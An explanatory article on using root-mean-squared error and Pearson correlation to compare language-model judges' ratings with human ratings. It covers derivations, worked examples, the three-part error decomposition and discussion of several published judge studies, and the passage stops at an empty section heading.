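# RMSE and Pearson correlation as measures of how well a language model's ratings match human ratings

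## The two measures and what they are computed from

Researchers use root-mean-squared error (RMSE) and the Pearson correlation coefficient (r) to compare a language model's ratings with human ratings of the same items. RMSE is a typical distance between the model's ratings and the human ones, while r measures how closely the two sets of ratings rise and fall together. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other, and researchers do not agree on which to publish.

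### Items, reference ratings and judges

To test a language model's ratings against human ratings, researchers need a set of items (exam answers, essays, chatbot replies, arguments), a rating scale, and people who have rated every item on that scale. An item's reference rating is its human rating, or the average if several people rated it. The language model then rates the same items. A model used this way is called a judge, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Human rating is slow and expensive, so if a judge does well on items that people have rated, researchers hope to use it on items that nobody has rated.

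In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had GPT-2, a very small and old language model, write three answers to each of 100 questions. Nine people scored all 300 answers from 0 to 100, and the average of their scores for each answer became its reference rating. Two small models that anyone can download, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times, and Tiwari averaged the three scores. This gives 300 pairs of numbers for each scoring model, where each pair is the model's average score and the reference rating for the same answer. The measures in this section are computed only from such pairs, without using the text of the answers or the model's reasons for its scores.

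Researchers also use the same formulas when a model answers a rating questionnaire itself instead of grading someone else's work. In *You Are Rejected!*, Fu and Shi (2025) gave 12 models a hiring questionnaire of 216 statements, such as "I am a tolerant person". Each model played an applicant for a software job and marked its agreement with each statement from 1 to 9. Fu and Shi then computed RMSE and r between these marks and a set of reference answers, which they treat as the employer's preferences. A large RMSE here means that the model presented itself differently from the applicant the employer wants. It is not evidence that the model would grade an essay badly.

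### The formulas

Suppose there are *n* items. Write $h_i$ for the reference rating of item *i* and $j_i$ for the judge's rating of it. The mean of each list is its sum divided by *n*:

$$\bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i \qquad\qquad \bar j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i$$

The offset is the judge's mean minus the human mean:

$$\text{offset} = \bar j - \bar h$$

The offset is positive when a judge rates answers higher on average than people do, and negative when it rates them lower. Tiwari, who calls it signed bias, found offsets of +23.04 points for LLaMA-3-8B and +9.54 for Qwen2.5-7B, so both judges rated GPT-2's answers higher on average than the nine people did.

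The spread of a list is its standard deviation, which measures how far the ratings typically lie from their own mean:

$$s_h = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(h_i-\bar h)^2} \qquad\qquad s_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i-\bar j)^2}$$

A judge that gives nearly everything a 6 or a 7 has a small spread. (Some software divides by *n* − 1 in place of *n*, which makes the spread slightly larger. All figures worked out here divide by *n*.)

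Offset and spread describe each list of ratings as a whole and ignore which rating belongs to which item. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* with five essays whose reference marks are 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker gives the same five marks in reverse order, so the offset is zero and the spreads are equal, but the worst essay receives the best mark. Only a measure computed from each item's pair of ratings, as RMSE and r both are, can detect this.

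RMSE starts from the difference between the two ratings of each item:

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i-h_i)^2}$$

RMSE is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's ratings and the human ratings. Taking the root puts the result in points on the rating scale, so an RMSE of 5 indicates much worse agreement on a 10-point scale than on a 100-point one. Squaring gives large misses extra weight, so one miss of four points adds as much to the sum of squares as sixteen misses of one point.

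The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the differences, without the squaring used in RMSE. RMSE is never smaller than MAE, and the two are equal only when every miss is the same size. A wide gap between them means that some misses are much larger than others. Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Subjectivity and Error*, trained a model to grade university exam answers worth between 6 and 18 points. On questions that had not appeared in its training, its MAE was 1.32 points and its RMSE 2.27, so some of the grades must have been a long way off.

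The Pearson correlation starts from each rating's distance from the mean of its own list:

$$r = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(j_i-\bar j)(h_i-\bar h)}{s_j\,s_h}$$

To compute the Pearson correlation, the difference between the model's rating and its mean rating is multiplied, for each item, by the difference between the human rating and the human mean. The product is positive when both ratings fall on the same side of their means. The correlation is the average of these products divided by the product of the two standard deviations. It has no unit and lies between −1 and 1. It is 1 when the pairs of ratings, plotted as points, lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 when they lie exactly on a falling one.

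The formula subtracts each list's mean and divides by each list's spread, so r stays the same if someone adds a constant to all of a judge's ratings or multiplies them all by the same positive number. Roucher's tutorial *Using LLM-as-a-judge for an automated and versatile evaluation* contains an accidental example. Its human ratings run from 1 to 4, and its judge scores from 0 to 10. To convert the judge's scores to the human scale, the code divides them by 10 and adds 1. The converted scores run only from 1 to 2, so an answer with top marks from both gets a 4 from the people and a 2 from the judge. The reported correlation of 0.567 is the same as a correct conversion would have given, but the error would have shown up in the RMSE.

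Rescaling or shifting the ratings leaves r unchanged only if the same multiplier and the same shift apply to every item. On the unseen questions, Gobrecht and colleagues found an r of 0.78 with grades in raw points and 0.61 with each grade as a share of the points available for its question. Raw points probably gave the higher r because any grader tends to give more points on an 18-point question than on a 6-point one, and that counts as agreement.

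Spearman's rank correlation applies the formula for Pearson's r to ranks (lowest, second lowest and so on) instead of ratings, so it reaches 1 whenever the judge and humans put the items in the same order, even if the points do not lie on a straight line. Papers sometimes confuse the two measures. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), for example, lists Pearson's r among rank-order statistics, although r depends on how far apart the ratings are as well as on their order.

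### A worked example

Five items have human ratings of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. A judge gives them 3, 5, 4, 7 and 6. Both lists have a mean of 5.

| Item | Human | Judge | Judge − human | Squared | Human − 5 | Judge − 5 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 5 | 4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
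| E | 7 | 6 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Sum | 25 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

The offset is 5 − 5 = 0. The squared distances of the human ratings from their mean are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, which add up to 10, so the spread of the human ratings is √(10/5) = 1.41. The judge's squared distances are the same numbers in another order, so its spread is also 1.41.

The squared differences between the five pairs of ratings add up to 4, so the RMSE is √(4/5) = 0.89 points. The products of the paired deviations from the means add up to 8, for an average of 1.6. Dividing that average by the product of the two standard deviations, 1.41 × 1.41 = 2, gives r = 0.80.

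The MAE is 4/5 = 0.80 points, the same number as r only by coincidence. Spearman's correlation is also 0.80. It has to equal r here because the ratings in each list are five consecutive whole numbers, and converting them to ranks only subtracts 2 from each.

Another judge agrees with the humans on the first four items but gives the last one a 3 where they gave it a 7. Its misses still total four points, so its MAE is still 0.80. But all four points fall on one item, so the RMSE doubles to 1.79. The correlation drops to 0.24.

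### The constant baseline

An RMSE of 0.89 is hard to call good or bad without a comparison. One useful comparison is the constant baseline, an imaginary judge that gives every item the average human rating. In the example, it would rate all five items 5. Its errors are the distances of the human ratings from their mean, so its RMSE equals their standard deviation, 1.41. The judge in the table does better, at 0.89. The judge with the four-point miss does worse, at 1.79, even though it matched the human rating on four of the five items.

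For the constant baseline, r is undefined because identical ratings have zero spread, which makes the formula zero divided by zero. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, returns "not a number" and a warning in this case.

The baseline has a slight advantage over a real judge because it uses the human average, which a real judge does not know. The reference answers that Fu and Shi print have a mean of about 6.1 and a spread of about 2.0, so answering 6.1 to everything would give an RMSE of about 2.0. Eleven of their 12 models did worse than that, with RMSEs between 2.11 and 2.78, and only DeepSeek-R1 did better, at 1.59. All 12 correlations were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.78, so even the eleven models with higher RMSEs had picked up some of the pattern in the reference answers. One of the two human volunteers who filled in the questionnaire did no better than those models,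 with an RMSE of 2.46 and an r of 0.07.

Fu and Shi attribute the distance between the models' ratings and the human ratings to the models' tendency to agree with nearly every statement. Their prompt must have contributed, because it instructed the models to give ratings of 7 to 9 to several kinds of statement.

### What researchers publish

Published tests of language-model judges differ a good deal in which measures they report. In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models grade 570 students' computer vision exams, and they mainly report the mean absolute error (MAE). The best set-up differed from the average of two human graders by a mean of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two graders differed from each other by 2.61. A teacher can read these figures directly as marks gained or lost.

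*AppellateGen* (2026), a test of how well AI systems write appeal court judgments, reports correlations but no error in points. Four legal experts reviewed 50 cases. The paper gives Spearman correlations of 0.45 to 0.77 between the model judge and the experts on four qualities of the writing, and Cohen's kappa, an agreement coefficient, for the predicted outcome. These figures don't show whether the model's scores for the writing were at the experts' level or well above it.

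When a paper omits the RMSE, a reader can sometimes calculate a lower bound from other reported figures. Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, report an r of 0.82 for a judge that scores from 0 to 5, but no RMSE. They also report that the judge matched the expert exactly in 55% of cases and came within one point in about 92%. The remaining 8% were off by two points or more, so the RMSE is at least 0.84.

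Medical studies tend to favor measures other than error size. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, reviewed 134 studies and found RMSE and MAE among the measures in use. But to compare results across studies, they used three widely reported measures that are not expressed in points on the rating scale: the rate of agreement, Cohen's kappa and correlation.

Other researchers report both correlation and error. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) gives r, MAE, RMSE and the offset, among other measures, for language models that grade mathematical proofs. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, Sapkota and Murshed (2026) report similar measures for the exams of 28 students, which each model graded under both a strict and a lenient prompt. On total exam scores, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the lenient prompt had the lowest RMSE of any combination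 of model and prompt, 10.66 points, and an r of 0.34. With the strict prompt, its RMSE was 15.24 and its r was 0.58, the highest in the study. An instructor would therefore choose the lenient prompt by RMSE but the strict one by correlation, although with only 28 students the difference between the two correlations could well be due to chance.

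## Why the two are reported together

The prompt with the lowest RMSE can differ from the one with the highest r, as it did in Sapkota and Murshed's exam study, because the square of the RMSE is the sum of three quantities, only one of which depends on r. A judge that rates every item exactly two points higher than humans do has a perfect correlation but an RMSE of 2. A judge can also have a fairly low RMSE while putting the items in the wrong order. This is the main argument for reporting both measures, which is already the convention among engineers who test software for predicting viewers' ratings of video quality.

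### The three parts of the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the RMSE before taking the root. Write $d_i = j_i - h_i$ for the difference between the judge's rating and the human rating of item *i*. For any list of numbers, the average of the squares equals the square of the average plus the variance (the standard deviation squared). The average of the differences is the offset, so

$$\text{MSE} = \text{offset}^2 + \text{variance of } d$$

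The variance depends on how far each difference lies from the average difference $\bar d$. That distance is the judge's deviation from its own mean, minus the human rating's deviation from the human mean:

$$d_i - \bar d = (j_i - \bar j) - (h_i - \bar h)$$

Squaring the right-hand side gives the squares of the two deviations, minus twice their product. Over all items, the squares average to $s_j^2$ and $s_h^2$. The product averages to $r\,s_j s_h$, because r is by definition that average divided by the two spreads. So

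$$\text{variance of } d = s_j^2 + s_h^2 - 2\,r\,s_j s_h$$

Subtracting $2 s_j s_h$ and adding it back turns the first part into a square, and the full formula becomes

$$\text{MSE} = \text{offset}^2 + (s_j - s_h)^2 + 2\,s_j s_h\,(1 - r)$$

The offset term is the error from rating too high or too low on average. The spread term, $(s_j - s_h)^2$, is the error from using more or less of the scale than people do. It is zero when the two spreads are equal, even if the judge gives its high ratings to the wrong items. The correlation term, $2 s_j s_h (1 - r)$, is the error from ratings that do not rise in a straight line with the human ratings. It is zero when r is 1, but it is also proportional to both spreads, so a judge that hardly varies its ratings has a small correlation term however low its r.

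None of the three terms can be negative, so an error of one kind never cancels an error of another. The RMSE reflects all three terms but does not show how large each one is. Gupta, Kling and colleagues (2009), in *Decomposition of the mean squared error and NSE performance criteria*, derive the same formula for computer models that predict river flow from rainfall. They warn that many combinations of the three terms produce the same MSE, which makes it hard to say why one model is better than another.

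### Four judges

The four judges below rate the five items from the earlier example, which people rated 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 (mean 5, spread 1.41).

| Judge | Ratings | r | RMSE | Offset term | Spread term | Correlation term | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 0 | 0 | 4.00 |
| B | 5, 6, 4, 5, 5 | −0.22 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.61 | 2.19 | 2.80 |
| C | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
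| D | 4, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |

Judge A adds two points to every human rating. Judge C doubles each item's distance from the mean, and judge D halves it. All three judges' ratings correlate perfectly with the human ratings, but using them could lead to very different decisions. If the pass mark were 6, two items would pass on the human ratings, four on judge A's, two on judge C's and one on judge D's.

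Judge B's ratings do not separate good items from bad ones. It gives the two lowest-rated items a 5 and a 6, and the highest-rated one a 5. But its ratings all lie near the middle of the human range, so it has a lower RMSE than judge A. Anyone who chose between them on RMSE alone would pick B over A, even though A's only fault is a constant error.

Real judges can resemble judge C. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) concerns language models that tidy up the output of decompilers, programs that turn compiled software back into readable source code. A judge and one human rater each scored 20 pairs of raw and tidied code. Their rankings were similar (Spearman correlation 0.77), and both preferred the tidied version in at least 18 pairs. But the gap between raw and tidied code was 2.8 times as large in the judge's scores as in the human's. Almost all of the disagreement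 was about the raw code, so this judge stretched only one end of the scale, whereas judge C stretches both. With one rater and 20 pairs, the comparison cannot show which of them was closer to the truth. However, the judge's gap was larger in 17 of the pairs, and the rank correlation did not reflect this.

The three terms describe the pattern of a judge's errors, and one mistake can contribute to all of them. The earlier judge with a single four-point miss has an MSE of 3.20, which divides into 0.64 for the offset, 0.06 for the spread and 2.50 for the correlation. Its offset of −0.8 comes entirely from that one item, so it does not mean the judge is harsh in general.

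### When a low RMSE rewards caution

The formula also shows when a judge beats the constant baseline, whose RMSE equals the human spread. If the offset is zero, the judge's MSE is below $s_h^2$ only when

$$s_j < 2\,r\,s_h$$

With a perfect correlation, a judge beats the baseline if its spread is less than twice the human spread. Judge C is at that limit, so its RMSE of 1.41 only ties with the baseline. With an r of 0.5, a judge with the same spread as the human ratings also only ties. With an r of 0.3, its spread has to be less than 0.6 times the human spread. Any offset makes the condition stricter.

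For a given r, the lowest possible RMSE is $s_h\sqrt{1-r^2}$, which a judge reaches when it has no offset and its spread is r times the human spread, $s_h$. A judge with an r of 0.5 and a spread of 1.41 on the five items has an RMSE of 1.41. Moving all its ratings halfway towards their mean would lower its RMSE to 1.22, although the ratings would contain no more information about the items. Gupta and colleagues found this to be a practical problem in hydrology, where a model tuned to minimise squared error tends to understate the variation in a river's flow, including its floods. A judge tuned in the same way would tend to understate how good the best answers are and how bad the worst ones are.

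Some researchers therefore measure the spread error from a different starting point. *A simple cognitive method to improve the prediction of matters of taste*, a study of how well one person's ratings predict another's, divides the squared error like this (in the notation used here):

$$\text{MSE} = \text{offset}^2 + (s_j - r\,s_h)^2 + (1 - r^2)\,s_h^2$$

Both formulas give the same total MSE, but they differ in which spread counts as correct. With $(s_j - s_h)^2$, a judge's ratings should vary as much as people's do, while with $(s_j - r\,s_h)^2$, they should vary less when r is lower. The judge with an r of 0.5 and a spread of 1.41 has no spread error under the first formula and a spread error of 0.5, a quarter of its MSE, under the second. A paper that reports how much of a judge's error comes from its spread needs to state which formula it used.

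### What the pair can tell a reader

The two measures are most informative together when both are good. *GENIUS* (2026) is a set of tests for image generators, in which a language model that can view images acts as the judge. To check the judge, *GENIUS* compared its scores for 100 images with those of five human experts. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.97 for the two image generators, and the MAE on individual qualities was between 0.06 and 0.11 points. An offset cannot exceed the MAE, so on average this judge was at most 0.11 points too generous or too harsh on any of those qualities.

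Li and colleagues advise readers of medical studies to interpret correlation and agreement separately. Across 13 studies in their review, the correlation between judge and experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.94, with a median of 0.69. Even a judge with a correlation of 0.94 could still be far too lenient.

When one measure is good and the other bad, comparing them helps explain why. A high r with a large RMSE means that the judge's ratings have the wrong offset or spread. A low r with an RMSE near the constant baseline suggests that the judge's ratings stay near the middle of the scale, as judge B's do.

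However, RMSE and r cannot separate the offset from the spread, because the squared error has three parts and they are only two numbers. Tiwari avoids this problem by reporting the offset alongside the correlation and the MAE. The two judges in that study had similar correlations, 0.275 and 0.340, but their offsets differed by more than 13 points. Adding two columns to a table, one for the offset and one for the judge's spread, removes the ambiguity.

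### Twelve models and a hiring questionnaire

Fu and Shi's hiring questionnaire is a useful test of RMSE and Pearson correlation because they published both measures for all 12 models, along with the reference answers. They use both because they think the best model's answers should deviate little from the employer's and follow the same trend.

The table lists the models in order of RMSE, with the two human volunteers and the constant baseline for comparison. The printed answer key is missing one of the 216 answers, but no possible value for it would change the baseline's RMSE by more than a few hundredths.

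| Respondent | RMSE | Rank on RMSE | r | Rank on r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.59 | 1 | 0.781 | 1 |
| Volunteer 2 | 1.91 | | 0.416 | |
| Constant baseline | 2.01 | | undefined | |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.11 | 2 | 0.404 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.13 | 3 | 0.468 | 6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.23 | 4 | 0.526 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.30 | 5 | 0.478 | 4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.31 | 6 | 0.475 | 5 |
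| DeepSeek 3.2 | 2.32 | 7 | 0.494 | 3 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 2.36 | 8 | 0.377 | 10 |
| Volunteer 1 | 2.46 | | 0.065 | |
| GPT-4o | 2.49 | 9 | 0.383 | 9 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 2.53 | 10 | 0.448 | 7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.67 | 11 | 0.160 | 12 |
| GPT-5-chat | 2.78 | 12 | 0.361 | 11 |

The model rankings by RMSE and Pearson correlation agree fairly well overall (Spearman correlation 0.71), and DeepSeek-R1 is clearly first on both. They differ in the middle and at the bottom. Gemini 2.5 Flash is second on RMSE but only eighth on Pearson correlation. GPT-5-chat has the worst RMSE, although its Pearson correlation is more than twice that of Qwen3-32B.

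Every respondent answered the same statements, so the human spread in the formula is the same for all of them. When two respondents have nearly the same r, a difference in their RMSE must come mostly from their offsets and spreads. Volunteer 2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5-chat all have correlations between 0.36 and 0.42, so they picked up about the same amount of the employer's pattern. Their RMSEs run from 1.91 to 2.78, mostly because they differ in how high they set their answers and how widely they varied them.

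The published figures do not show whether GPT-5-chat's error came from an offset or from the spread of its answers. Its RMSE and r are consistent with answers that were 2.05 points too high on average and had a spread of only 0.73, and equally consistent with answers that had no offset and a spread of 2.78. Other evidence in the paper favors an offset. Fu and Shi marked some statements as negative, meaning that the employer wants applicants to disagree with them. DeepSeek 3.1 rated these 6.8 on average, which is agreement, and rated the positive statements 8.3.

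Fu and Shi checked whether the models simply preferred high numbers by reversing the scale for two DeepSeek models, so that 1 meant strong agreement and 9 strong disagreement. DeepSeek 3.1's average rating on the positive statements dropped from 8.3 to 2.5, so it was responding to the content of the statements and tended to agree with them. Instructions in the prompt to give high ratings could also move the models' ratings away from the employer's answer key. The prompt included an instruction to give an 8 or a 9 to anything about learning and curiosity, but the employer's answer to "I have a strong sense of curiosity" is 4.

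Fu and Shi treat an RMSE above 2.0 as considerable misalignment, and that threshold is almost exactly the RMSE of the constant baseline. Always answering with the neutral 5 would give an RMSE of 2.30, which is lower than seven of the models' RMSEs. The condition $s_j < 2\,r\,s_h$ explains why so many models do worse than the baseline. Ten of the 12 correlations are below 0.5, so a model with one of these correlations whose answers vary as much as the employer's cannot beat the baseline, even with no offset.

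Fu and Shi ran each model only once, on one questionnaire with one answer key. With 216 statements, a correlation of around 0.45 has a standard error of roughly 0.055, so the models ranked second to eighth on r could easily change places on a similar questionnaire. The key is also not fully consistent, giving 9 for "I tend to learn by doing" and 7 for "I learn by doing". DeepSeek-R1's lead is large enough to be credible despite these limitations, but the order of the models behind it is not reliable on either measure.

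Psychologists have studied the same problem in questionnaires that people answer. In *Cross Validated Temperament Scale Validities Computed Using Profile Similarity Metrics*, Legree, Kilcullen and Young (2017) studied a US Army questionnaire for officer cadets. They note that such questionnaires are usually scored by the distance between a cadet's answers and a key. They replaced that distance with three separate scores: the correlation with the key, the squared difference between the cadet's mean and the key's mean, and the variance of the cadet's answers. Using data from 5,191 cadets, they worked out how much weight to give each score when predicting a cadet's place in the order of merit, then applied those weights to cadets tested two years later.

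The reweighted scores correlated 0.41 with the order of merit, compared with 0.32 for the usual ones. Legree and colleagues conclude that a plain distance may be an arbitrary mixture of its parts. The same criticism applies to RMSE, whose formula gives each of the three terms a weight of one regardless of how the ratings will be used. Part of the improvement may have come from a different change, however, because on five of the six scales Legree and colleagues also replaced the official key with the average cadet's answers when computing the correlation.

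### The same split on real ratings

Few tests of language-model ratings publish the three terms. Kolling, Moussa and colleagues (2026) publish them in *SCRIBE* for a method that represents word meanings as numbers, which they use to predict brain activity. Four language models rate from 0 to 6 how strongly a property applies to a word, such as how strongly "bus" is associated with visible movement, and the method averages the four ratings.

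Context can change a rating, since a bus parked at a station moves less than one speeding down a highway. Kolling and colleagues therefore collected ratings from 921 people for 323 pairs of a word and a property. People rated each pair with no sentence, with a sentence meant to weaken the property, and with one meant to strengthen it. Each reference rating in the table is the average of eight people's ratings. The bottom row compares the new human ratings with those Binder and colleagues published in 2016.

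| Compared with the new human ratings | r | Offset term | Spread term | Correlation term | MSE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no sentence | 0.73 | 1.09 | 0.07 | 1.43 | 2.59 | 1.61 |
| Models, weakening sentence | 0.69 | 1.19 | 0.11 | 1.35 | 2.64 | 1.62 |
| Models, strengthening sentence | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.43 | 2.31 | 1.52 |
| Older human ratings, no sentence | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 1.24 | 1.45 | 1.20 |

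With no sentence, the models rated properties 1.04 points lower than people did, and this offset accounts for 42% of the squared error. Noise in the human averages accounts for another 0.36 out of a total of 2.59. The strengthening sentences produced the lowest correlation of the three conditions but also the lowest RMSE. RMSE fell because the offset shrank to −0.68, which took 0.62 off the squared error, while the mismatch in spread added only 0.34.

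The correlation term stayed at 1.43 even though r fell from 0.73 to 0.64. The human ratings had a spread of about 1.1 points when the sentence strengthened the property, compared with 1.5 for the words alone, and the same lack of correlation adds less to the error when the spread is smaller. The term is therefore a poor substitute for r when the conditions differ in spread.

Kolling and colleagues compare the models' errors with those of randomly shuffled ratings, which had an MSE of 6.53 in the condition with no sentence. Shuffled ratings are easy to beat, because shuffling destroys the correlation but keeps the offset and both spreads. The constant baseline is harder to beat, with an RMSE that would be about 1.5 with no sentence, 1.3 with a weakening sentence and 1.1 with a strengthening one. The models did worse than this baseline in all three conditions, despite correlations of 0.64 to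 0.73.

Without the offset, the models' RMSE would be 1.22 for the words alone and 1.21 for the weakening sentences, both better than the baseline. For the strengthening sentences it would be 1.36, still worse than the baseline of 1.1, because the models' ratings had a spread of about 1.8 points, above the limit of $2\,r\,s_h$, which was about 1.4.

The older human ratings show how much a reader would miss with only one of the two measures. They correlated 0.77 with the new human ratings, and the models' ratings correlated 0.73, so by correlation the models did nearly as well as another group of people. But the models' squared error was much larger, at 2.59 compared with 1.45 for the older ratings, and the offset accounts for 0.94 of that 1.14 difference. The correlation supports the claim that the models' ratings roughly reflect which properties belong to which words, but it doesn't justify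 using their scores as if people had given them. Kolling and colleagues note that uses which depend on absolute scores may need calibration.

Individual models also rank differently on the two measures. On the 535 words in the older set, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had an r of 0.74 and an MSE of 1.53. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B had a lower r, 0.69, but also a lower MSE, 1.32. Without the opening sentence of the prompt, which told the models they were experts at such ratings, Qwen's MSE rose to 2.57 and Llama's to 2.03, reversing their order on that measure. Qwen's r fell only from 0.69 to 0.62, so reporting correlation alone would have hidden that its squared error had almost doubled.

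## The case for correlation alone

Some researchers would use correlation alone and leave out the size of the error. They think a judge's skill lies in telling better items from worse ones, and that error size mixes this skill with habits such as rating generously or avoiding the ends of the scale. They prefer correlation because, in their view, it ignores those habits and measures only the skill.

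### An early version from machine translation

Graham (2015) made this argument before language models were used as judges. The paper, *Improving Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, is about programs that predict how good a machine translation is without seeing a correct one. Researchers usually ranked these programs by the size of their errors, often the mean absolute error (MAE). Graham pointed out that a program could lower its MAE without getting better at telling good translations from bad ones, either by matching the average and spread of the human labels in the test set or by keeping its predictions close to the average. Graham proposed ranking the programs by Pearson correlation instead, since neither change raises it.

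The idea caught on quickly. The organisers' slides for that year's competition, the *4th Quality Estimation Shared Task*, listed the entries by r and cited Graham. The best entries reached an r of only 0.39 when predicting how much editing each sentence would need. There was also evidence that training programs to minimise MAE did harm. In *Limitations of MT Quality Estimation Supervised Systems*, Moreau and Vogel found that programs trained this way made serious mistakes on the best and worst translations, where cautious predictions are furthest off.

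Those programs learned from human labels, so they could pick up the labels' average and spread. A language model given only a prompt usually sees few human ratings or none. If its average matches the human average, that may be partly luck. The objection to RMSE is then that it rewards a lucky guess, rather than that it can be gamed.

### A dataset of rated arguments

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) makes a fuller case for language-model judges. The dataset, now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), covers questions without agreed answers in areas such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Each item pairs a text that defends a position with a critique of that text. The 2025 version had 951 critiques of 442 positions. Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated some. A short critique usually took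 5 to 15 minutes to rate.

The raters give each critique seven scores from 0 to 1:

- centrality: how much the position depends on the point under attack
- strength: how well the attack on that point succeeds
- correctness: how far the critique's claims are true
- clarity: how unambiguous it is after careful reading
- dead weight: how much of it has nothing to do with criticising the position
- single issue: how far it keeps to one point
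- overall: how good it is as a whole

One position text is an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes. Three raters gave the critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another critique is that the "ought" is hidden in the second premise, and the same raters gave it 0.95, 1 and 1. A judge that cannot tell these two critiques apart lacks the skill that Cooper and colleagues want to measure, even if its average rating equals the raters' average.

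### How squared error rewards caution

Cooper and colleagues object that the MSE depends heavily on how extreme a judge's ratings are. Suppose every human rating is either 0 or 1, and a judge is right 80% of the time. If it answers 0 or 1, its squared error is 0 on the items it gets right and 1 on the rest, so its MSE is 0.20. Now suppose it answers 0.17 in place of 0 and 0.83 in place of 1. Its squared error is about 0.03 on the items it gets right and 0.69 on the rest, so its MSE falls to 0.16. The new answers contain no more information about the items than the old ones, and r is the same because each new answer is the old one multiplied by 0.66, plus 0.17.

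The best amount of caution follows from the earlier formula for the squared error. With no offset, and with r and the human spread fixed, the MSE changes with the judge's spread at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\text{MSE}}{d s_j} = 2 s_j - 2\,r\,s_h$$

This rate is zero at $s_j = r\,s_h$, the best spread given earlier. In the yes/no example, suppose half the human ratings are 1 and the judge errs equally often in both directions. Then r is 0.6 and the human spread is 0.5, so the best spread is 0.3. The judge has this spread if it answers 0.2 and 0.8, which are very close to the figures Cooper and colleagues chose.

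Shrinking ratings towards the middle lowers MSE most for weak judges. With no offset, a judge whose ratings have the same spread as the human ratings has an MSE of $2(1-r)s_h^2$. Shrinking the ratings to the best spread lowers this to $(1-r^2)s_h^2$, a reduction of 5% if r is 0.9 but 40% if r is 0.2. Shrinking can therefore reverse the order of two judges. A judge with an r of 0.40 and the best spread has an MSE of $0.84s_h^2$. A judge with an r of 0.55 and the same spread as the human ratings has a higher MSE, $0.90s_h^2$, although its ratings follow the human ones more closely.

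The way researchers collect ratings can have the same effect. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), a follow-up that uses LMCA, Qwen 3.6-27B rates each critique from 0 to 9. The rating is the average of the ten digits, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. A model that splits its probability evenly between 1 and 9 therefore gets a 5, but if it had to pick one digit, it would get a 1 or a 9. Its squared error would differ between the two methods even though the probabilities are the same.

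In the yes/no example, the cautious answers raise the MAE from 0.20 to 0.30, because the absolute error is lowest when the judge commits to the more likely answer. But when human ratings cluster around a middle value, caution usually lowers the MAE too, and Graham's criticism applies to this case.

There is also a case for rewarding caution. A judge that is right 80% of the time and answers 0.8 reports its uncertainty accurately. Someone who has to act on the rating of a single critique is better off with that 0.8 than with a 1 that is wrong a fifth of the time. Cooper and colleagues do not deny this, but they doubt that it is worth measuring when the main interest is how models order the critiques.

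### Guessing the average

Cooper and colleagues also object that the size of a judge's error depends on what it expects before it assesses anything. The average overall rating in their dataset is a little over 0.3. A judge that understands none of the critiques and gives them all that average is the constant baseline. One that understands just as little but gives them all 0.6 has an offset of about 0.3, which adds about 0.09 to its MSE. Cooper and colleagues do not regard this difference as an interesting skill, because neither judge can tell a good critique from a bad one.

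Only a few frontier models had a lower MSE on the overall score than the constant baseline, although many more ordered the critiques better than chance. Anyone reading the MSEs alone would conclude that most models had learned nothing useful about the critiques.

Whether matching the average human rating is a skill depends on how clearly the scale is defined. On a vague scale from "bad" to "good", one person's 0.3 may be another's 0.6 simply as a matter of taste. But Cooper and colleagues wrote a detailed rubric that specifies what the different scores stand for. If a judge has the rubric and still averages 0.6 when the human average is 0.3, it has misapplied the rubric. That seems to be a failure of judgement, and correlation does not detect it.

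### A loss that ignores the scale

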